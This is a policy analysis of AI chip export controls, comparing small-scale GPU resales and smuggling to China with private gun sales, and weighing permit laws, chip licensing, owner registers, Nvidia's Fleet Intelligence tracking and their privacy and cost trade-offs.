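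The known cases fit this. Epoch AI lists a dozen alleged diversions totaling about 157,000 chips. Two of them, the Super Micro case and the unproven suspicions about Megaspeed, make up 83 percent of the total. The two smallest, involving a Shenzhen merchant with 60 chips and a college student with six, make up 0.04 percent. Such a list will always miss small deals, so their true share must be higher, but it would have to be hundreds of times higher to reach even a tenth.

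China has many small vendors, and Epoch doesn't know how much of their stock comes from large shipments that someone has split up and how much comes from many small smugglers. If small smugglers supply a large part of it, the list above badly understates small-scale smuggling.

The number of GPUs needed also falls over time. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between three and sixty each year. At the slowest of those rates, a model that takes 10,000 GPUs today would take about 1,100 in two years, or 139 eight-GPU purchases. This matters less if the controls are meant to keep American companies ahead of Chinese ones, because a buyer who can match today's models in two years is still two years behind. But if they are meant to keep a particular dangerous ability out of certain hands, a delay is no protection, and the case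 for watching small sales grows stronger every year.

### Where chips are harder to control than guns

When 1,250 people each sell a gun to a stranger, they may arm up to 1,250 strangers, but the harm from each sale doesn't depend on the others. If 1,250 companies each sell a server to the same network of buyers, the buyers end up with a training cluster, even though no single server could train a leading model. Nobody looking at one sale could see the danger. The servers may not need to be in one building, either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute (2026)* cites research showing that large training runs can now be spread across sites using about a hundredth of the network capacity they once needed.

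However, someone has to pool the GPUs. A man who wants a gun for a robbery can buy one and never buy another, but a pooler has to buy constantly, spend large sums and ship heavy equipment. A duty on brokers could reach him without affecting the companies that sell to him once. This works only while he is in a country where American rules have some force. If many small exporters each send a few servers abroad and someone in Shenzhen combines them, there is no American pooler to license.

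The buyer's location is a bigger difference. An American felon commits a crime by having a gun, so police can arrest him and take it. Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China, as Epoch AI notes, so nobody there has a duty to seize them. That undermines tracing, which works for guns because police keep recovering them. American investigators seldom recover a smuggled GPU running in a Chinese data center, and without its serial number they can't start a trace, however complete the records are.

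Officials can sometimes detect smuggling without having any particular chip in hand. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares Chinese and Malaysian trade figures for 2024 and 2025, when China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia and Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. This kind of comparison can reveal billions of dollars' worth of missing servers, but it could never detect the diversion of just eight servers.

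The foreign buyer may also have government backing, which would let him overpay, wait and absorb losses. CNAS (2023) still described independent entrepreneurs more than state-backed networks, but expected larger and more organised schemes to follow. Such schemes did follow, but they relied on large orders through front companies rather than small resales.

Profits are high enough to attract people with no such backing. Epoch AI lists one reported deal in which hardware worth about $50 million at the manufacturer's price sold for $103 million, and another in which $180 million of hardware sold for $230 million. At the smaller markup, 28 percent, a smuggler would gross about $60,000 on a single used H100 server, which is more than many people earn in a year. That might tempt a one-time seller, even if it would not interest a large one.

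A GPU seller's ignorance of who the end user is poses a harder problem than a gun seller's. In a private pistol sale, the buyer is usually the person whose record matters. But a company may sell a server to a lawful broker in Texas, who resells it to a lawful customer in Florida, and the barred buyer could be three sales away. A background check on the first buyer would find nothing, so a chip rule also needs reports from later owners.

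### When a few GPUs are enough

Training a model takes thousands of GPUs, but running it takes very few. Barnett says a single cluster of a few GPUs is enough, and that the files for the largest openly released models total about one terabyte. A server with eight H200s has just over that much memory, so it could hold such a model. With H100s, it would take two servers, which together cost roughly $440,000.

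For a buyer who only wants to run a model, one resale can be enough, which makes the comparison with guns much closer. A limit of 100 items per quarter would be useless because far fewer would be dangerous. If someone released a model that could help its users make a biological weapon, any eight-GPU server in the world could be used to misuse it. Nvidia sold enough Hoppers in 2024 alone to fill about 340,000 such servers.

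Barnett accepts this and draws a conclusion that gives little support to chip reporting. He thinks controlling every small cluster may be prohibitively difficult, so governments should stop anyone from training such a model in the first place. On his view, a rule on small resales would come too late to do much good.

The barred user can also rent, which is easier than buying. Epoch AI assumes a rental price of about $2 an hour for an H100 in 2025, so eight would cost about $16 an hour. Renting eight for a few days would cost less than the broker's commission on a server, and nobody reports rentals of that size. Closing the resale gap without covering small rentals would mainly inconvenience people who want to own the hardware.

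Some users would still prefer to own a server, because a cloud company can watch what its customers do, cut them off and answer a subpoena about them. A group planning a serious crime over many months might pay $440,000 for that privacy. An unrecorded sale would matter to such a group about as much as an unrecorded gun sale matters to an armed robber. There is no public evidence of a case like this, but a seller who never learns what the server is for would have nothing to report.

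### The weakest premise

The weakest premise is that small GPU resales share the features that make private gun sales harmful. They do share the features that let gun sales go unrecorded, and in some respects the problem is worse for chips, because the barred buyer is abroad and may be several lawful sales removed from the original owner. Most small resales would go unreported under the CNAS draft because it doesn't cover them.

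The main obstacle to acquiring GPUs for training through small private purchases is the number needed, and buyers have better alternatives. Smuggled chips may make up about a third of China's computing power, which is a serious failure of export control, but nearly all of the traced volume came from large orders. American policy has also made small leaks of older chips less important. CNAS (2026) calculates that the January 2026 rule could let China legally buy up to 850,000 H200s. A smuggler would need more than 106,000 eight-GPU purchases to match that. Licensed sales may never get close to the limit, however, and the argument is weaker for newer Blackwell chips, which remain barred.

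The premise that private gun sales supply barred buyers is also less useful for the argument than it appears. The unrecorded sales that ATF can tie to crime come mainly from people who repeatedly buy and resell guns without a licence. The closest match among GPU sellers is a broker who buys from many small owners, not a company that sells its old servers once. Compared that way, the two trades are much more alike, because in each an unlicensed person buys repeatedly from owners who have no reason to ask where the goods are going.

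## Ways to bring private sales under a reporting rule

An occasional seller may never sell again and gains little from doing the paperwork. Requiring him to use a dealer for a background check works only if he goes to one, and a marketplace can report his sale only if he sells there. Lawmakers can also license the buyer, hold the last recorded owner responsible until someone reports a sale, or check the item itself from time to time.

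### Permits to buy a gun

Connecticut has required a permit to buy a handgun since October 1995, whether the seller is a shop or a private individual. To get the permit, the buyer gives fingerprints, passes a background check and takes a safety course of at least eight hours. A private seller only has to ask for the permit, which is easier than arranging a check.

Missouri's old permit law also created a record of the sale. The county sheriff checked the buyer and issued a permit, and whoever handed over the gun had to return the permit with the gun's make, model and serial number written on it. This let Missouri police trace a pistol past its first buyer until the state repealed the law in August 2007.

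In *Association Between Connecticut's Permit-to-Purchase Handgun Law and Homicides* (2015), Kara Rudolph and colleagues compared Connecticut with a synthetic control. They found about 40 percent fewer gun homicides in the law's first ten years than the comparison predicted. Killings by other means did not fall in the same way, which suggests that a general decline in violence was not the cause.

But most of the comparison came from Rhode Island, a state of about a million people, where a few extra killings move the homicide rate noticeably. John Lott, an economist who opposes such laws, objected that the study stopped in 2005 although later figures were available. McCourt and colleagues later used data up to 2017 and still found a fall, but a smaller one of 28 percent, so the choice of end date did matter.

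Daniel Webster and colleagues (2014) estimated that gun homicides in Missouri rose by roughly a quarter in the first years after the repeal. McCourt and colleagues put the rise at 47 percent over a longer period, but they also found that homicides without guns rose by 18 percent, which the repeal can't easily explain. The 2007 repeal bill also widened the right to use deadly force in self-defence, and killings in St. Louis increased after the police shooting in nearby Ferguson in 2014. Lott argued that Missouri's murder rate had already been climbing before the repeal.

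Webster's team also found that the share of Missouri's crime guns first sold by shops inside the state grew from about 56 percent before the repeal to about 72 percent by 2012. The increase fits the idea that traffickers no longer needed to buy in other states, and a general rise in violence would not by itself produce it.

One adoption and one repeal of a permit law are a small sample, but the results point in opposite directions, as expected if permits work. Siegel's comparison of 48 states is consistent with those results. Permits probably reduce gun homicides, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

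Some states, such as Illinois, require a licence to have a gun as well as to buy one. Prosecutors there can charge an unlicensed person found with a gun without having to prove that the sale took place after a background check law began.

Permit requirements take buyers time and money. Maryland, for example, requires fingerprints, a four-hour course and a wait of up to 30 days. Gun owners argue that this burdens a constitutional right and falls hardest on people with little money or time. A federal appeals court upheld Maryland's law in 2024. Permits that leave the decision to an official can also be used to discriminate. Opponents of North Carolina's pistol permit, which the legislature repealed in 2023, pointed out that sheriffs had used it to refuse Black applicants. Clear criteria and a right of appeal address much of this objection, but they don't reduce the time and money that buyers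 must spend.

### Foster's proposal to license chips

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who once designed chips, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require advanced processors to have a licence to operate, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which summarises his interview with MIT Technology Review. A chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect.

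He has wanted something like this since at least May 2025, when Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reported that he planned to require location tracking and to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Blocking startup would be harder to build. The Chip Security Act took up only location tracking, so officials could see where a diverted chip was but could not switch it off, as Infobae notes.

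Foster's plan is closer to a licence to have a gun than to a permit to buy one. A buyer in Shenzhen could own a smuggled server but could not use it without a licence. A company in Ohio that bought a used server from a broker would have to apply for a licence to use it, even if neither the broker nor the previous owner had reported anything.

This depends on details that Foster has not published. If the licence belonged to the chip and never expired, a new owner could keep using the chip. If it belonged to the owner and needed yearly renewal, each buyer would have to identify themselves within a year. It is also unclear what "connect" would mean for a cluster that a company keeps off the internet. A front company could lend its licence to a smuggler, so officials would probably still need to check the chip's location.

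H100s already on the used market are a further problem. Nvidia might be able to add a licence check through a software update, but an owner who wanted to avoid the check would refuse the update. The plan would work best for chips that manufacturers haven't made yet.

### Keeping the last owner answerable

In California, someone who sells a car has five days to notify the state. Until he does, he may get the buyer's parking tickets, so he has a selfish reason to report the sale even if the state doesn't know about it.

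Some countries use a similar approach for guns. In Great Britain, when one certificate holder sells or gives a gun to another, both must notify the police within seven days. Certificate holders must also report a gun that is lost or destroyed. Germany gives both parties two weeks to report a transfer. If police later ask to see a gun registered to someone, that person must produce it or explain where it went. Anyone who can't do so risks a penalty and the loss of the right to own guns.

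Requiring both the buyer and the seller to report a sale makes lying harder. If a seller reports a made-up buyer, the lack of a matching report will reveal the lie. Under the CNAS draft, only a chip's previous owner files a report, so BIS would have nothing to compare it with.

There is little published evidence on how accurate the British and German registers are. Germany's national register opened in 2013 with the merged files of more than 500 local offices. The law gave those offices until the end of 2017 to clean up the data, which suggests that the merged files contained a fair number of errors. British police can correct their register when certificates come up for renewal every five years, by comparing the recorded serial numbers with those on the guns in the owner's cabinet. Neither register covers people who got a gun illegally.

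Canada's government first estimated that licensing gun owners and registering their guns would cost taxpayers about C$2 million after fees. In 2002 the auditor general expected the program's cost to exceed C$1 billion by 2005. Parliament abolished the register of ordinary rifles and shotguns in 2012 and ordered the records destroyed. Much of the difficulty came from registering, for the first time, millions of guns that people already owned.

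A register of data-center GPUs would need far fewer entries from far fewer owners than a firearms register. Its weak point would be owners who disappear. A hunter with a house and a gun licence has something to lose by not reporting a sale, but a shell company doesn't. A start-up that has closed can't answer the registry's inquiries, so whoever winds it up would have to report the sale of its GPUs.

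Writers on chip governance have proposed a refundable deposit to give owners a reason to report. The manufacturer would pay, say, 5 percent of a chip's price, and the register would return it in yearly instalments to the recorded owner at the time. For a $30,000 chip, the deposit would be $1,500, returned at $300 a year for five years. The owner of a used eight-GPU server would collect $2,400 a year by registering it. A smuggler would ignore a 5 percent deposit, since even the smaller markup in Epoch AI's examples was 28 percent. But officials could use unclaimed deposits to identify which chips to ask about.

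### Could Nvidia's serial numbers be the starting list?

A chip register would need an initial list of chip owners, which the CNAS draft lacks. Nvidia is the obvious source, but its sales records often don't show which data center received a chip. Deccan Chronicle's *Computers Being Smuggled With Our Chips* (2026) reports that, according to Jensen Huang, Nvidia sells chips to computer manufacturers, which build them into systems for data centers and cloud providers. Nvidia's list might therefore name Dell or Super Micro as the first buyer of a GPU that a Colorado start-up has used for three years.

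BIS would have to match chipmakers' records with server makers' records. Nvidia and AMD could supply the serial number of every chip and the server maker that received it, and each server maker could add the customer. BIS could then write to those customers and ask them to confirm what they still have. The list would be wrong wherever someone had already resold a server, but the replies would help correct it. The start-up would have good reason to name the broker who bought its servers, because it is the last recorded owner and broke no law by selling to him, though it might have lost the invoice.

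Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, that no company alone can stop smuggling and that Nvidia was "firmly committed to sharing information" with the government. Nvidia could easily show that commitment by handing over the serial numbers. It would no doubt object that its customer list is commercially sensitive, but BIS already handles such information in licence applications and could keep the list confidential.

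### Does Fleet Intelligence reach a resold chip?

Nvidia said on November 30, 2026, that it would require foreign neoclouds to use the Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool is free and monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). That is less than 4 percent of the number of Hopper GPUs Nvidia sold in 2024 alone.

The operator of a data center installs and enrols a small program on each server. The program sends readings such as temperature, power use and errors to a service that Nvidia runs, and the operator sees the whole fleet on a dashboard. On the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, the chip also signs a set of measurements with a built-in key, and Nvidia's server checks them, so a faked serial number should not get through. The tool can monitor Hopper GPUs such as the H100 but cannot verify them in this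 way. Most of the used GPUs on sale are Hopper or older.

Suppose a neocloud in Singapore sells ten of its servers to another company there. The seller would normally wipe the machines first, which would delete Nvidia's software agent. Even if the agent survived, the new owner could remove it. Nvidia designed it as opt-in software that customers install themselves, and said in 2025 that it cannot change how a GPU operates, so removing it would not stop a GPU from working.

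Nvidia or an auditor might still notice that 80 GPUs had stopped reporting. An official could then ask the last known owner what happened to them, much as with a register, as long as that owner was a neocloud covered by the requirement. But a GPU also stops reporting when it breaks or the operator turns it off, and the missing signal would not identify a buyer.

CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tracking requirement covers only "some" overseas cloud providers. It therefore excludes the Colorado start-up, which is American, and a Singapore bank running one used server, which is not a cloud provider. The tool doesn't cover private owners who buy second-hand unless they sign up voluntarily.

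Nvidia has not announced a penalty for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*, or a start date, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It could stop selling to providers that refuse. Huang said it did so when Megaspeed blocked some inspections, according to The Korea Times. That threat works on a company that wants next year's chips, but it matters much less to someone who has only ever bought used ones.

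### Registering very small clusters

Some people who want to halt the development of the most advanced AI have proposed thresholds far below the CNAS limit of 100 items in three months. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested in a 2025 book that as few as nine of the best GPUs of 2024 might need international monitoring. The institute's draft treaty of the same year would require countries that signed it to find clusters of more than 16 H100s or their equivalent and move them to facilities that inspectors could monitor.

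Reporting rules usually apply to sales, but a rule could instead require anyone with more than a set number of chips to declare how many they have. A resale would show up when the seller's declared total fell and the buyer's rose. A broker who bought eight servers from eight owners would have to declare his stock after the third purchase, but under the CNAS draft he could buy all eight without anyone filing a report.

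The paperwork might be manageable. If all of the roughly 3.4 million H100-equivalents held by smaller owners were in clusters of 17 H100s, there would be 200,000 clusters to register. That is an extreme case, since many owners have hundreds or thousands of chips, but even 200,000 is less than twice the number of people and companies that hold a federal firearms licence.

A single server would fall below even this very low threshold. One server can be enough to run a large open model, so the threshold would not stop someone who wanted only to do that. A seller could also split a larger stock among several companies, though the draft counts chips together if they are in one place or networked to work together.

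The draft treaty would also need China's agreement. If China signed, smuggled servers in Shenzhen would have to be declared there, which no American rule can require. There is little sign that China would sign, and without it the treaty would mainly register chips whose owners were not hiding them.

### Privacy, cost and overreach

Lists of owners can leak. In 2022 California's justice department accidentally published the names and addresses of about 192,000 people who had applied for permits to carry a concealed gun. A thief could use such a list to find houses with guns. Governments can reduce the danger by recording who has a licence but not which guns they own, but police then can't trace a gun through the list. With chips, the worry is mainly commercial. A competitor could learn from a register how much computing power a company has, and readings from Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence show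 how heavily its chips are used. Nvidia has published the agent's code so that customers can see what it collects, but they still have to trust Nvidia's handling of the data.

Chip makers' main objection is cost. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, has said that mandatory tracking could be expensive, according to The Straits Times' *Tougher curbs on AI chip sales to China likely*. In March 2026 the association called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia staff told him in technical discussions that they could do the tracking, though they put nothing in writing and Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points to working prototypes on H100s and argues that chips already send out so much data that a location check would add little.

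The campaigners have the stronger argument on location checks. But nobody has shown that Foster's licence would work on millions of chips, and a fault in the licensing server could shut down a hospital's computers along with a smuggler's. Resellers also lose time to compliance. Richard Rudometkin, who runs global sales at the server company International Computer Concepts, told Martin that customers in Malaysia who had already passed screening now faced another layer of compliance, but said the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped his customers get approval.

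Trade groups also warn that tracking would put off foreign buyers and hand business to Chinese competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. The warning is more convincing about a chip that someone in Washington can disable than about one that only reports which country it is in. An early draft of the Chip Security Act reflected that difference. It prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process, and it excluded consumer hardware, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Foster could meet that standard by letting owners appeal before a licence lapsed, but foreign governments might still refuse to depend on chips that need American permission to run.

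Gun groups fear that a register would lead to confiscation, and the same concern applies to chips. For most chip reporting proposals the fear is speculative, because BIS would only learn who owned the chips. In the draft treaty, however, registration is openly the first step toward moving privately owned clusters into monitored facilities. Supporters think the danger from advanced AI justifies that, but owners who disagree have good reason to oppose the register too. A government that wanted only to catch smugglers would get their cooperation more easily if it ruled out the second step in law, as Congress has tried to do for guns.
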